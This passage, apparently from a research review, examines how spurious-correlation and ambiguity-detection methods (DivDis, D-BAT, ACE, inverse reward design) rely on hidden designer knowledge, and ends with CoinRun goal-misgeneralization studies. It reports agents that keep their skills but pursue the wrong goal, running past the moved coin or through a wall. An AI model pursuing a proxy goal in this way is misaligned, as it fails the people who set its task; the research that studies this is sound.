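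Group labels can also be a poor guide when the validation set contains few exceptions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes validation data with only two examples from a minority group. A model that guesses at random between two classes has a one-in-four chance of getting both right, so at least one of 20 independent guessing models would almost certainly score perfectly on that group. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers chose the value of a setting by validation accuracy averaged over groups, and the resulting model generalized worse than another they had already trained.

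Model selection with group labels remains common. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) picks the best checkpoint of every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods designed to work without group labels. The paper states this clearly and lists which baselines use the labels at which stage. Using the same criterion for every method makes the comparison consistent, but it doesn't show how the methods would rank without the labels, since the drop from removing them ranged from 10.4 to 24.4 points in Idrissi and colleagues' study.

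### Replacing group labels with other signals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, looked for a simple replacement. They compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training over 10,000 models. They found that selecting models by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class the model handles worst, was "surprisingly effective" without any group labels.

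CelebA shows why choosing models by worst-class accuracy can work. Blond men make up about 6% of the blond class but less than 1% of the whole dataset. If JTT's accuracy on blond men fell by 40 points, its accuracy on the blond class would fall by about 2.3 points, which is much easier to notice than the 0.4-point fall in average accuracy. The criterion should help less if the classes are equally common and the exceptions are spread evenly between them, because worst-class accuracy is then close to average accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that higher worst-group accuracy can come with worse results on other measures, such as worst-case precision, so even a perfect substitute for group labels would not settle which model is best.

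Other methods try to infer the group labels. *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) does this with two "twin" classifiers:

1. It splits the training data in half at random and gives each twin one half.
2. When one twin confidently misclassifies an example from the other's half, the other twin learns to copy the mistake. This pushes both twins towards the spurious feature.
3. It chooses the twins' settings by the number of copied mistakes.
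4. It uses the twins' mistakes to assign every training and validation example to an inferred group, and another algorithm can then use these groups for training and selection.

In the cow-and-camel example, a twin that has learned the background would classify an unfamiliar cow on sand as a camel, and XRM would mark that photograph as an exception. The paper reports that algorithms perform as well with these inferred groups as with human annotations. The counting rule assumes that the mistakes come from a spurious feature, but mislabelled or unusually difficult photographs could also produce confident mistakes.

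*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) also removes group labels from both training and validation. Its method, uLA, pretrains a model without labels and adjusts the classifier's output scores. On five datasets, it did better than other methods that used no group labels, and about as well as methods that used them only in validation. According to the paper, existing benchmarks differ from real applications, where nobody knows which combinations of features are missing or rare.

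*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) proposes a way to find exceptions without stopping training early, which removes one of JTT's most sensitive settings. After training, Kumar applies a fixed perturbation to each input and checks whether the prediction changes. Predictions tend to stay the same for examples that fit the spurious rule, but change more easily for exceptions that the model has memorized one by one. Rebalancing the training data with the detected examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, about four-fifths of the improvement from using true group labels (85.8%). However, the ERM baseline is 28 points below the one that Idrissi and colleagues tuned with group labels, so the size of the gain depends heavily on how one tunes the baseline. The method also still requires someone to choose the perturbation.

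Tuning with and without group labels may also give similar results because the validation data themselves reveal the spurious feature. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 90.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with group-annotated validation data and 89.3% without the annotations. But its method, POTER, uses the labelled validation photographs as a reference for training as well as for selection, and in Waterbirds these include many birds on the wrong background. About 60 annotated reference photographs were enough to reach 89.8%. The paper limits its claim to cases where the validation data represent the test distribution.

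Domain generalization has seen a similar attempt. Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, select the model with the lowest value of

0.8 · (classification loss) + 0.2 · (difference between domains)

They measure the difference between domains by comparing the distributions of the network's features. They also prove that, for a fixed classifier, the smallest achievable difference between seen and unseen domains never grows as one allows more classification error. Choosing the model with the lowest error may therefore favour features that don't transfer. To avoid extremes, they consider only models between the 5th and 50th percentiles of validation loss. They chose the weight of 0.2 heuristically and say that values from 0.1 to 0.3 worked similarly.

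Lyu and colleagues applied the rule to 12 algorithms in DomainBed. The rule selected better models than training-domain validation for seven algorithms on PACS, eight on VLCS (another set of photographs) and nine on the hard domain of Colored MNIST. On PACS, the average over the 12 algorithms still fell by 0.4 points, because the losses were larger than the gains.

On Colored MNIST, the average rose only from 10.2% to 11.4%, and the best result was 15.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. One likely reason is that red and green are about equally common in both training domains, and colour differs between the domains only in how often it matches the label. A network that uses only colour therefore has almost the same distribution of features in each domain, so the rule has little to penalize.

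Worst-class accuracy, XRM and Kumar's procedure all depend on exceptions in the labelled data, so they do not carry over to complete correlation. Without exceptions, the background rule is 100% accurate on both classes, XRM's twins have no cows on sand to misclassify, and Kumar's procedure has none to detect. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* studies data in which some combinations of features are missing and reports that existing robust methods perform poorly there.

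### Is source accuracy enough for DivDis?

Lee and colleagues claim that DivDis needs only held-out source labels for tuning. To support this, they tested every combination of four weights for the mutual-information loss (from 1 to 1,000) and four for the optional term that controls the mix of predicted labels (from 0.1 to 100) on the original Waterbirds. For each combination, they measured average accuracy on source and target data, and worst-group accuracy on target data. Settings that did well on one measure tended to do well on the others. A similar test on CelebA, averaged over three seeds, showed the same pattern.

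In both datasets, the correlation is incomplete, so a model that uses only the spurious feature loses accuracy on held-out source images. The grids also cover such a wide range that some settings may have disrupted learning altogether, which would lower all three measures. Source accuracy can rule out such settings even when the correlation is complete, but it can't distinguish between two settings that fit the source labels equally well.

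Daniels and colleagues make the same objection for complete correlation. They instead propose total validation loss, which adds the loss on held-out labelled source data to the disagreement loss on held-out unlabelled target data. When they calculate this score for ACE, they keep the weight of the disagreement loss at 1 and the lower bound fixed, whatever weight they used in training. Otherwise a setting could get a better score just by giving disagreement less weight.

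Take the earlier example of 1,000 balanced target photographs, 100 of which show a conflict, with a lower bound of 0.1. Compare two pairs of heads that are always 99% confident in their answers:

| Pair of heads | Source loss | ACE target loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the background | 0.02 | 9.23 | 9.25 |
| One follows the animal, one the background | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Source data cannot distinguish the pairs of heads, but total validation loss is clearly lower for the pair that has separated. The loss would be just as low if the heads fit the source labels but separated because of an irrelevant feature, so a low loss can't show that they have found the features people care about.

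Daniels and colleagues measured how well each criterion tracked test error on five datasets with complete correlation, using three seeds per method. Test error covered both features, so a method did well only if it recovered both the animal and the background.

| Method | Total validation loss and test error | Source validation loss and test error |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Almost perfectly correlated | Negatively correlated |
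| DivDis | Correlated, depending on the mix rate | About uncorrelated |
| D-BAT | Correlated, depending on the mix rate | Strongly correlated |

This is good evidence against relying on source data to tune DivDis under complete correlation. For ACE, choosing the lowest source loss would tend to select a worse model, perhaps because heads fit the source labels slightly less well as they separate. Source loss is more useful for D-BAT, perhaps because it rises when the second model disagrees too much. Daniels and colleagues used it to choose D-BAT's checkpoints, though not its other settings.

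Total validation loss was also most reliable when a method's assumption about the mix rate was correct, so someone who doesn't know the mix rate can't be sure how far to trust this criterion for DivDis or D-BAT. This also affects the comparison between the methods. Daniels and colleagues admit that a fixed weight of 1 is less justified for the other two methods and that D-BAT's best weight is probably below 1 in most cases. They still used total validation loss to tune D-BAT's weight, which may explain why their values were larger than its developers recommend.

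### What oracle knowledge remains in ACE

Choosing settings by total validation loss requires no target labels, which is an improvement over earlier practice. But the lower bound on the mix rate has to be chosen separately, because this criterion takes it as given.

Daniels and colleagues suggest training ACE with many different bounds and watching for a rise in validation loss. In the example with 100 conflicts among 1,000 photographs, the confident true pair has a target loss of 0.04 at a bound of 0.1. At a bound of 0.2, half of the selected photographs show no conflict, and the loss rises to about 4.6. The rise would be less abrupt in practice because training would change the heads to reduce the loss. Someone also has to decide how large a rise is too large.

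Their rule is to take the highest bound whose validation loss is still within the 20th percentile of an estimated distribution of losses. They say they chose this threshold ad hoc, using oracle information about the true mix rate and test performance. Elsewhere, they describe the threshold as 20% of the range of validation loss, which could lead to a different bound. The rule also needs many training runs, because they varied both the overall bound and the bound for the smallest conflicting group.

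They tried the rule on four image datasets. Validation loss gave a very strong signal of the mix rate on the two synthetic sets and a moderate one on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, which supports the idea that unlabelled data contain usable information about the mix rate. But they set the threshold knowing the right answers, so the results don't show that it would work for somebody else, and they say that future work should test it on other datasets and models. The main comparison with DivDis and D-BAT uses fixed bounds of 0.1 and 0.5, so it doesn't depend on this rule.

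Choosing between separate and pooled bounds also still relies on oracle knowledge, because the choice depends on how the conflicts are distributed. The main results use whichever form worked better on each kind of dataset.

They also tuned the weight of the disagreement loss on target data with the default mix rates, usually close to 0.5, and kept the same weight when they changed the rate. In early experiments, the best weight had differed little across rates. This step used no target labels, but the data contained far more conflicts than a user facing a mix rate of 0.1 would have, so the results at that rate don't test whether the tuning would work with only that user's data.

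On the original Waterbirds, Daniels and colleagues selected ACE and DivDis by total validation loss but switched to source accuracy for D-BAT, because total validation loss had led to "extremely poor performance". They disclose the switch in a footnote, and it helped a competitor rather than ACE. But they needed labels to recognize the poor performance, and a user without those labels would have had no reason to switch.

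## What does a hand-chosen set of hypotheses give away?

A method can report ambiguity only between rules in its hypothesis space, which someone has to choose before anyone tunes the method or collects unlabelled photographs for it. If the space contains only an animal rule and a background rule, the method will find that both fit the cow-and-camel photographs, but the designer has already done the harder part by naming them. If it contains only background rules, the method will report nothing, even though the photographs are just as ambiguous.

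### A robot that has never seen lava

This is easy to see with robot rewards, because designers often write the hypothesis space down as a list of features. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and penalizes grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered, and may drive through it.

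Their remedy is for the robot to treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, not as a definition of it. The reward is a weighted sum of features, w · φ. In the simplest case, φ counts the squares of each terrain on a route and w holds a weight for each terrain. Alice writes down some weights, w̃. The robot assumes that she had the training environment in mind and tended to choose weights that lead to good behaviour there. Bayes' rule then gives

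P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the robot's prior belief about the true weights, φ̃ is the average feature count of the routes that w̃ produces in training, and β measures how good Alice is at choosing weights. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the weights she could have written.

No training route crosses lava, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in every term of Z(w), and the lava weight drops out of the fraction. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

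Suppose training has settled the weights at 10 for the target, −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, and the prior allows −10, 0 or 10 for lava. In a new environment, a short route crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava, and a long route crosses six squares of dirt. A cautious planner compares each route's lowest value under the weights that are still plausible.

| Treatment of lava | Features | Short route | Long route | Cautious choice |
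|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has its own weight | target, dirt, grass, lava | (1, 2, 0, 1): −2, 8 or 18 | (1, 6, 0, 0): 4 | Long route |
| Counts as dirt | target, dirt, grass | (1, 3, 0): 7 | (1, 6, 0): 4 | Short route |
| Counts as grass | target, dirt, grass | (1, 2, 1): 5 | (1, 6, 0): 4 | Short route |

When lava shares a weight with dirt or grass, each route has only one possible value, so the robot has no uncertainty to be cautious about and crosses the lava. All three rows have the same training evidence and differ only in the list of features. A designer who lists lava as a separate feature has already thought of it.

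A cautious robot's choice also depends on how the designer codes a feature. Suppose the fourth feature records the absence of lava, with 1 for the long route and 0 for the short one. The worst case is then 8 for the short route and −6 for the long one, so the robot chooses the short route through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognize this problem, so they measure features relative to a reference point. Before the main experiment, they compared several reference points on two of the lava tasks, and the average feature counts from training worked best. They disclose this, but it means they chose part of the planner by its results on the kind of problem it was meant to solve.

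### How the experiments represent terrain

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested four versions of the lava problem. The first gives the robot a ready-made indicator for each terrain, including lava, as in the top row of the table. They present this version as a proof of concept and say assuming an indicator for terrain nobody planned for is unrealistic.

The second version is close to a planted-feature test. Two sensors each report grass, dirt or target. They always agree in training, but on lava one reports grass and the other target. Because each sensor has its own weight, training leaves open which one Alice's reward should depend on, so the robot heads for a target that both sensors confirm. If the designers had averaged the sensors into one reading, lava would have counted as half target and half grass. With the weights used above, the robot would have assigned it a value of exactly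 3.5 and detected no conflict.

In the other two versions, the robot sees 50 numbers for each square, and no single number stands for lava. Each terrain has its own distribution over these numbers. Alice bases her reward either on the raw numbers or on the output of a classifier she trained to recognize grass, dirt and target. Inverse reward design avoided lava about as well with the raw numbers as with ready-made indicators, but every method did much worse with the classifier. The raw-number result is good evidence that the robot can be uncertain about lava without the designer naming it.

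The representation must still allow for that uncertainty. The average appearances of three training terrains can determine at most three directions in a 50-dimensional weight vector, so the reward for a fourth terrain that looks different will probably depend on weights that training left undetermined. If each square is described by only three numbers, training may determine all the weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that coding terrain by its red, green and blue values would probably leave the true reward outside the hypothesis space.

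Their own illustration, with yellow targets, green grass and red lava, shows how badly this could go. On a screen, yellow is red plus green, so a linear reward that gives yellow a value of 10 and green −3 must give red 13. The robot would then assign lava a higher value than the target, with no uncertainty.

The experiment also doesn't measure false alarms. Lava is the only unfamiliar terrain in the test environments, and the score is the share of runs in which the robot enters it, so a robot that avoided everything new would get a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

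Later methods still use a fixed list of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the reward is linear in pre-specified features, which may be hand-coded or learned. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot looks for features that a person's demonstrations leave unclear. It first simulates policies that take a feature into account and policies that ignore it, to learn how much the feature varies in each case. If the demonstrations provide only weak evidence about a feature, the robot fills in a template to say, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations. The robot can ask about distance to the laptop only because someone put that feature on the list.

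### Choosing the number of heads

A designer who sets the number of heads gives away less than one who lists the features, but still gives the system the number of rules to look for. Lee and colleagues use two heads by default, and most of their benchmarks have two competing features. Daniels and colleagues define the problem so that these numbers match, with one classifier for each human concept that fits the source labels.

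A toy task from Lee and colleagues shows how much choosing the right number of hypotheses can help. The inputs are points on a plane. The labelled points of one class lie in the top-left quadrant and those of the other in the bottom-right, while the unlabelled points cover all four quadrants. A vertical or horizontal line through the centre separates the classes, as does any line through the centre that slopes upward from left to right.

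DivDis rewards independence, which for straight lines through the centre of this square means that the lines are at right angles. The vertical and the horizontal are the only such pair that also fits the labels. Two linear heads should therefore converge to the two rules that each use a single coordinate.

Lee and colleagues also trained 20 heads on this task, each restricted to a straight line. The heads spanned the full range of lines that fit the data, including the diagonal. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that enough heads can cover all the candidates. But 20 lines can't all be at right angles to one another, so most of the heads use a mixture of the two coordinates. If the lines were evenly spaced from vertical to horizontal, 18 of the 20 would be mixtures. Someone who saw only these heads would find a continuous range of rules and have no reason to conclude that the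 task had two features. The restriction to straight lines also kept the heads from learning stranger rules that fit the labels equally well.

Extra heads can disagree about photographs in many more ways. A third head that has to differ from both the animal head and the background head might use brightness or camera angle. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads may disagree on unrelated features. This can happen even with two heads, and each additional head adds another chance of it. Such a disagreement isn't always a mistake, since brightness may match the label in the source data. But the experimenters planted only two features, so their scores can't show whether a third head has found a real ambiguity or an accidental one.

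More heads also make ACE harder to set up, because the number of patterns of disagreement grows from 2 with two heads to 2⁴ − 2 = 14 with four. If an overall lower bound of 0.1 is split evenly among 14 patterns, each pattern's share of a batch of 64 images is less than half an image. ACE rounds this down to zero and trains on no disagreements. The version of ACE that pools the patterns avoids this problem.

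### Architecture and pretraining as a hypothesis space

Nobody writes down the hypothesis space of a neural network, but a researcher who chooses a network also chooses, in effect, which hypotheses the heads are likely to find, because architecture and pretraining make some rules much easier to learn than others.

Benoit and colleagues (ICLR 2024) measured the effect of this choice on DivDis and D-BAT. They used ten networks, two trained from scratch and eight pretrained on ImageNet in different ways, and tested them on Waterbirds-CC and on Office-Home, which contains images of 65 kinds of everyday object. For Office-Home, they trained on product pictures and clip art and tested on real-world photographs.

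The table shows five of the ten networks. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. MoCo-v2 and MAE are ways of pretraining without labels. The scores are worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy for Office-Home. The DivDis scores are from the better of its two heads.

| Network | Waterbirds-CC: ERM | Waterbirds-CC: D-BAT | Waterbirds-CC: DivDis | Office-Home: ERM | Office-Home: D-BAT | Office-Home: DivDis |
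|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

Using the second-best of the ten networks instead of the best lowered D-BAT's accuracy by 10.5 points on Waterbirds-CC and 17.3 on Office-Home, and DivDis's by 21.1 and 14.8. The best network also depended on the dataset. The transformer pretrained with labels came first for both methods on Office-Home, but with DivDis on Waterbirds-CC its worst-group accuracy was only 22.7%, well below chance. ImageNet accuracy didn't predict which network would do best either, since the MAE transformer had the highest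 ImageNet accuracy but was well behind the leader in all four comparisons.

Both original papers used a ResNet-50 pretrained with ImageNet labels, which turned out to be the best of the ten networks on Waterbirds-CC. This network is such a common default that its use doesn't suggest either team searched for it. But someone who started from another reasonable default would have seen the method perform much worse. Searching for the right network would bring back the problem of steering, because a choice among ten networks can carry up to 3.3 bits about the target labels.

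The disagreement loss still makes a large difference in some cases. With the standard ResNet-50 on Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT raised worst-group accuracy from 30.1% to 67.7%. But on Office-Home, it added only 3.3 points with the best network, much less than the difference between networks.

To investigate what kind of rules the heads learn, Benoit and colleagues also trained two copies of a network on a head's labels, starting from different initial weights, and measured how often the copies agreed on new images. Copies agree often when a rule is easy for the network to learn, and less often when the labels are random.

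In one test, researchers divided the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two classes and planted a second labelling that networks learn easily. The intended labels had an agreement score of 0.83 and random labels 0.63. The D-BAT and DivDis heads scored 0.82 and 0.81, but their accuracy on the intended classes was only 60.1% and 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Training the heads to disagree had led them to regular rules that networks learn about as easily as the intended one but that don't match it.

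Pretraining can bring the two closer together. In a similar test on Waterbirds, all the heads had agreement scores between 0.86 and 0.91, with or without pretraining on ImageNet. Pretraining raised worst-group accuracy from 25.3% to 59.1% for D-BAT and from 28.9% to 81.3% for DivDis. One likely reason is that ImageNet's categories include many bird species. That can't be the whole explanation, because DivDis did poorly with the labelled transformer.

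The unlabelled data also affect performance. On MNIST-CIFAR, Benoit and colleagues found large drops in performance at unsuitable mix rates, and retuning the weight of the disagreement loss for each rate didn't make up for them. The effect was much smaller on CelebA-CC. When the mix rate fell from 1 to 0.5, D-BAT's average accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.8%, while average accuracy rose from 84.8% to 86.1% for a version of DivDis that trains its heads one at a time. These averages could hide larger changes in small groups.

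The right network and the right unlabelled data also depend on each other. Benoit and colleagues showed this with one fixed set of training images on which three rules gave the same labels: the intended rule, a rule that a simple fully connected network tends to learn, and a rule that a ResNet-18 tends to learn. They then built two sets of unlabelled images for D-BAT. In each set, the intended rule always gave the opposite label from one network's rule and was unrelated to the other's, with the networks' roles swapped between sets.

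| Intended rule is the opposite of | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's preferred rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet-18's preferred rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT's first model learns whichever rule its network is biased towards. The second model learns to disagree with the first, so it finds the intended rule only when that rule and the first model's rule give different answers on the unlabelled images. The experiment is deliberately artificial and covers only D-BAT, but it shows that someone who knows a network's biases could make either architecture outperform the other without changing the training data or any target label.

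Adding heads did not compensate for a weaker network. Benoit and colleagues took the second-best network for each method and dataset and increased the number of heads from two to five. The best DivDis head stayed between 48.4% and 51.7% on Waterbirds-CC and fell from 55.9% to 53.1% on Office-Home. D-BAT's best score stayed at 57.1% on Waterbirds-CC, but that score can't fall because D-BAT keeps its earlier models as it adds new ones. Its third, fourth and fifth models scored about 45%.

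DivDis got worse as the number of heads grew to 64. A preliminary investigation suggested that the loss is hard to optimize when it averages over all pairs of heads (2,016 pairs for 64 heads), and that combining the pairs differently might work better. The results are therefore evidence against adding heads to these two methods as they stand, but they don't rule out that a wider set of hypotheses could help.

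### When the true goal is missing

A hypothesis space can also leave out the person's actual goal. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the example of a person who pushes a robot arm down to make it carry cups close to the table, when the robot has no feature for distance to the table. Ordinary Bayesian learning divides all of the probability among the available goals, so it treats the push as evidence for one of them, even if none explains it well.

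Their remedy uses a standard model of human behaviour, in which the probability of an action u under goal θ is proportional to

exp(−β · Cθ(u))

where Cθ(u) is the cost of the action if θ is the person's goal. When β is large, the person nearly always picks the cheapest action. When β is zero, they act at random as far as that goal is concerned. Researchers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it together with the goal. If β comes out low for every goal, the robot has reason to think that its list is missing something.

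As a simplified example, suppose the robot considers only two goals, keeping away from a laptop and keeping the cup upright. The person can push the robot's arm in three ways.

| Push | Cost if the goal is to avoid the laptop | Cost if the goal is an upright cup |
|---|---|---|
| Down towards the table | 1 | 2 |
| Away from the laptop | 0 | 2 |
| Turning the cup upright | 2 | 0 |

The person pushes the arm down. If the two goals are equally likely at first and β is fixed at 3, the robot assigns 95% probability to the goal of avoiding the laptop, because that goal explains the push slightly less badly than the other. If β is equally likely to be 0 or 3 at first, the robot assigns 93% probability to β = 0 and remains almost evenly split between the goals, at 53% to 47%. The high probability of β = 0 is a sign that neither goal explains the push, and the robot gets this sign without being told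 about the table.

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea with demonstrations and with physical corrections of a robot arm. They describe the results as promising, but they only used motion-planning tasks with small hypothesis spaces. They also warn that a wrong goal may explain a person's input fairly well, and the robot will then attribute the mismatch to slight noise when the right goal is actually missing. This is more likely with a richer hypothesis space, because some goal on the list will usually fit, and the robot then needs much more input before every goal fits poorly.

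If background and animal are completely correlated, the background rule explains every source label even when the hypothesis space omits the animal rule. The inferred β stays high, and the robot has no reason to doubt the background rule. Likewise, a list of target, dirt and grass can explain everything Alice does in a world without lava. Inferring β can reveal a missing goal once the evidence conflicts with every goal on the list, but complete correlation prevents that conflict during training.

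### Candidate goals from a language model

A language model could reduce the need for hand-written lists, since it can suggest goals that the designer didn't think of. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a person's instructions to choose among the many reward functions that can explain the same demonstration, and a language model helps when the instructions are ambiguous. Because the instructions are openly given as supervision, success shows that the robot can use a hint about the intended feature, but not that it can notice the ambiguity by itself.

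*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) asks language models to name a person's hidden goals. Its prompts include formal descriptions of a planning problem and the plan that the person wants a robot to follow. The model must list all the goals it already knows about and any missing ones it thinks the person has. One prompt states that the robot's goals are underspecified and form a subset of the person's goals. This statement is reasonable in an experiment on identifying hidden goals, but it would reveal the answer in a test of whether a system can detect ambiguity.

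The planning files may also narrow the choice, because such files normally define the terms for stating a goal. If they allowed ten goals that the robot didn't already have, there would be 1,023 possible combinations of missing goals. Even with that many options, the model wouldn't have to generate any goal that the files couldn't express.

A language model may also have learned about the planted feature from its training data, the same problem that arises when research agents recognize Colored MNIST by name. Many papers on Waterbirds identify the background as the spurious feature, and a model trained on large amounts of web text has probably learned from some of them. Removing the dataset's name might not help, since a description of birds pasted onto land and water would identify it almost as well.

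General knowledge could lead to the same answer. A model that knows cows often stand on grass can suggest the background as a possible rule even if the benchmark was not in its training data, and it could use the same knowledge on a real farm. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare the model's score on a well-known planted feature with its score on one they invented after its training data ended. The new feature would have to be about as easy to guess as the old one. If they replaced the grass with a faint mark in the corner of each photograph, for example, a lower score might only mean that the mark was a less obvious candidate.

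## Does the problem arise for agents that ask for help?

An agent that plays a game or controls a robot can respond to ambiguity by stopping to ask a supervisor, which a classifier usually can't do. It needs a rule for when to ask, and most rules compare a measure of uncertainty or unfamiliarity with a threshold. If designers set the threshold using situations where they know that two goals conflict, the agent may ask at the right moments only because of the designers' knowledge.

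### A coin at the end of every level

Much of the research on this question uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) handle unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the far left of each level, avoids obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the far right. An agent that learns to go right therefore earns the same reward on every level as one that learns to reach the coin.

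In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated these goals by putting the coin at a random place in the test levels. Their agents still avoided obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

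The failure depends on an almost complete correlation in training between the coin and the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes agents that were trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level and learned to find them anywhere. A few rewarded examples that separate the two features can thus resolve the ambiguity, so anyone who claims that an agent noticed it unaided has to show that training included no such examples.

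There are other candidate goals besides the coin and the right-hand side. Langosco and colleagues' agents had two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it in all 114 cases. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to go right.

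### One question about two goals

Aligned AI, the company behind ACE, reported that an agent using ACE could solve this problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, say that it "uses no new reward information in the new environment". They describe the procedure as follows:

1. The agent trains on levels with the coin at the end and learns which situations bring a reward. ACE receives each situation as the last two images, with a grey bar that encodes the agent's action.
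2. The agent explores 50 levels with moved coins, going mainly right, and saves the images from the first 50 time steps. It receives no reward there.
3. ACE compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to going right and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looks at an image that scores highly under each candidate and picks the coin.
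5. The agent trains for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the coin reward.

Armstrong and colleagues then tested the agent on 50,000 other levels with moved coins. They compared it with an agent given only the original training, a policy that moves and jumps to the right at random, and a "prudent" version of ACE that skips the human choice and pursues the average of both candidate rewards.

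| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin | Lead over the simple policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple policy | 55.50% | – |
| Original training only | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result "more than a four-fold improvement" because 16.20 is over four times 3.63. In absolute terms, ACE got the coin on 12.6 percentage points more levels than the agent with only the original training. Half of that gain appeared only after a person chose between the goals. The researchers disclose this choice, which is one bit of supervision.

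The result is good evidence that ACE can recover a useful coin reward from unlabelled images, because the agent turned back for coins that the ordinary agent ignored. But the designers also gave the agent help that the claim about reward information does not cover. They knew that the coin's position would separate the two goals, and they let the agent explore and practise on levels where they had moved the coin. The ordinary agent never practised on such levels. A control agent that practised there for 100,000 steps while rewarded for going right would show how much of the gain came from the practice.

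Armstrong and colleagues describe ACE as proprietary and don't give its loss, settings or the network that learned the candidate rewards. They also don't explain how they chose the 50 levels, the mostly rightward exploration or the length of the extra training, or how many versions they tried. If they made any of these choices by checking how often the agent got the coin, they could have steered the result in the same way as with target labels. Daniels and colleagues later published a loss for ACE classifiers, but this doesn't show how Armstrong and colleagues tuned the CoinRun agent.

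In this version, the agent always presents its two candidates, so the experiment has no threshold for asking and doesn't test whether ACE can notice ambiguity. To test that, Armstrong and colleagues would also have needed levels where the coin stayed at the end and the agent should have had nothing to ask.

### Asking when the agent is uncertain

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied when an agent should ask for help. They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and a second, the "expert", on levels with moved coins. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever it asked, the expert chose its next action.

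Five of their seven rules for asking use the probabilities that the agent assigns to its possible actions. The agent asks for help when its most probable action, or the action it has picked, has a low probability or a low logit (the raw score behind the probability). It can also ask when the probabilities have high entropy, meaning they are spread widely over the actions. The other two rules use Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to place familiar inputs close to a central point and scores each input by its distance from that point. One rule applies it to the raw image of the game, and the other to the agent's internal representation of that image.

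Trinh and colleagues set every threshold on ordinary levels. For example, they recorded the probability of the agent's most probable action at every step, and the agent later asked for help whenever this probability fell below the 20th percentile of the recorded values. They also tried many thresholds instead of choosing a best one, and compared the rules at equal rates of asking, so they could not tune a threshold on the levels with moved coins.

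Under these conditions, all seven rules helped the agent get the coin more often than it did alone. The two anomaly detectors did better than the five rules based on action probabilities, though the one that used raw images only barely did. But a control agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step, clearly beat those five rules and did about as well as the anomaly detectors.

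The random control shows that a higher score doesn't mean the agent noticed anything. The expert knows how to reach a moved coin, so its help is useful even if the agent asks at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked well because they brought in the expert early, before the agent could run past the coin. Agents that used action probabilities to decide when to ask mostly asked at the far right wall, where the coin was in training, and rarely when they came across the coin.

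The rates of asking support the same conclusion. On ordinary levels, a threshold at the 20th percentile makes the agent ask on 20% of steps by definition. On levels with moved coins, the agent also asked at a rate very close to each threshold's percentile, so moving the coin barely changed how uncertain it was overall.

Trinh and colleagues tried the anomaly detectors only after they had seen the agent ask too late, so knowledge of the moved coin influenced their choice of methods. They say so, and because the new rules didn't clearly beat random asking, the redesign didn't create a false success.

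### Does the agent represent the coin?

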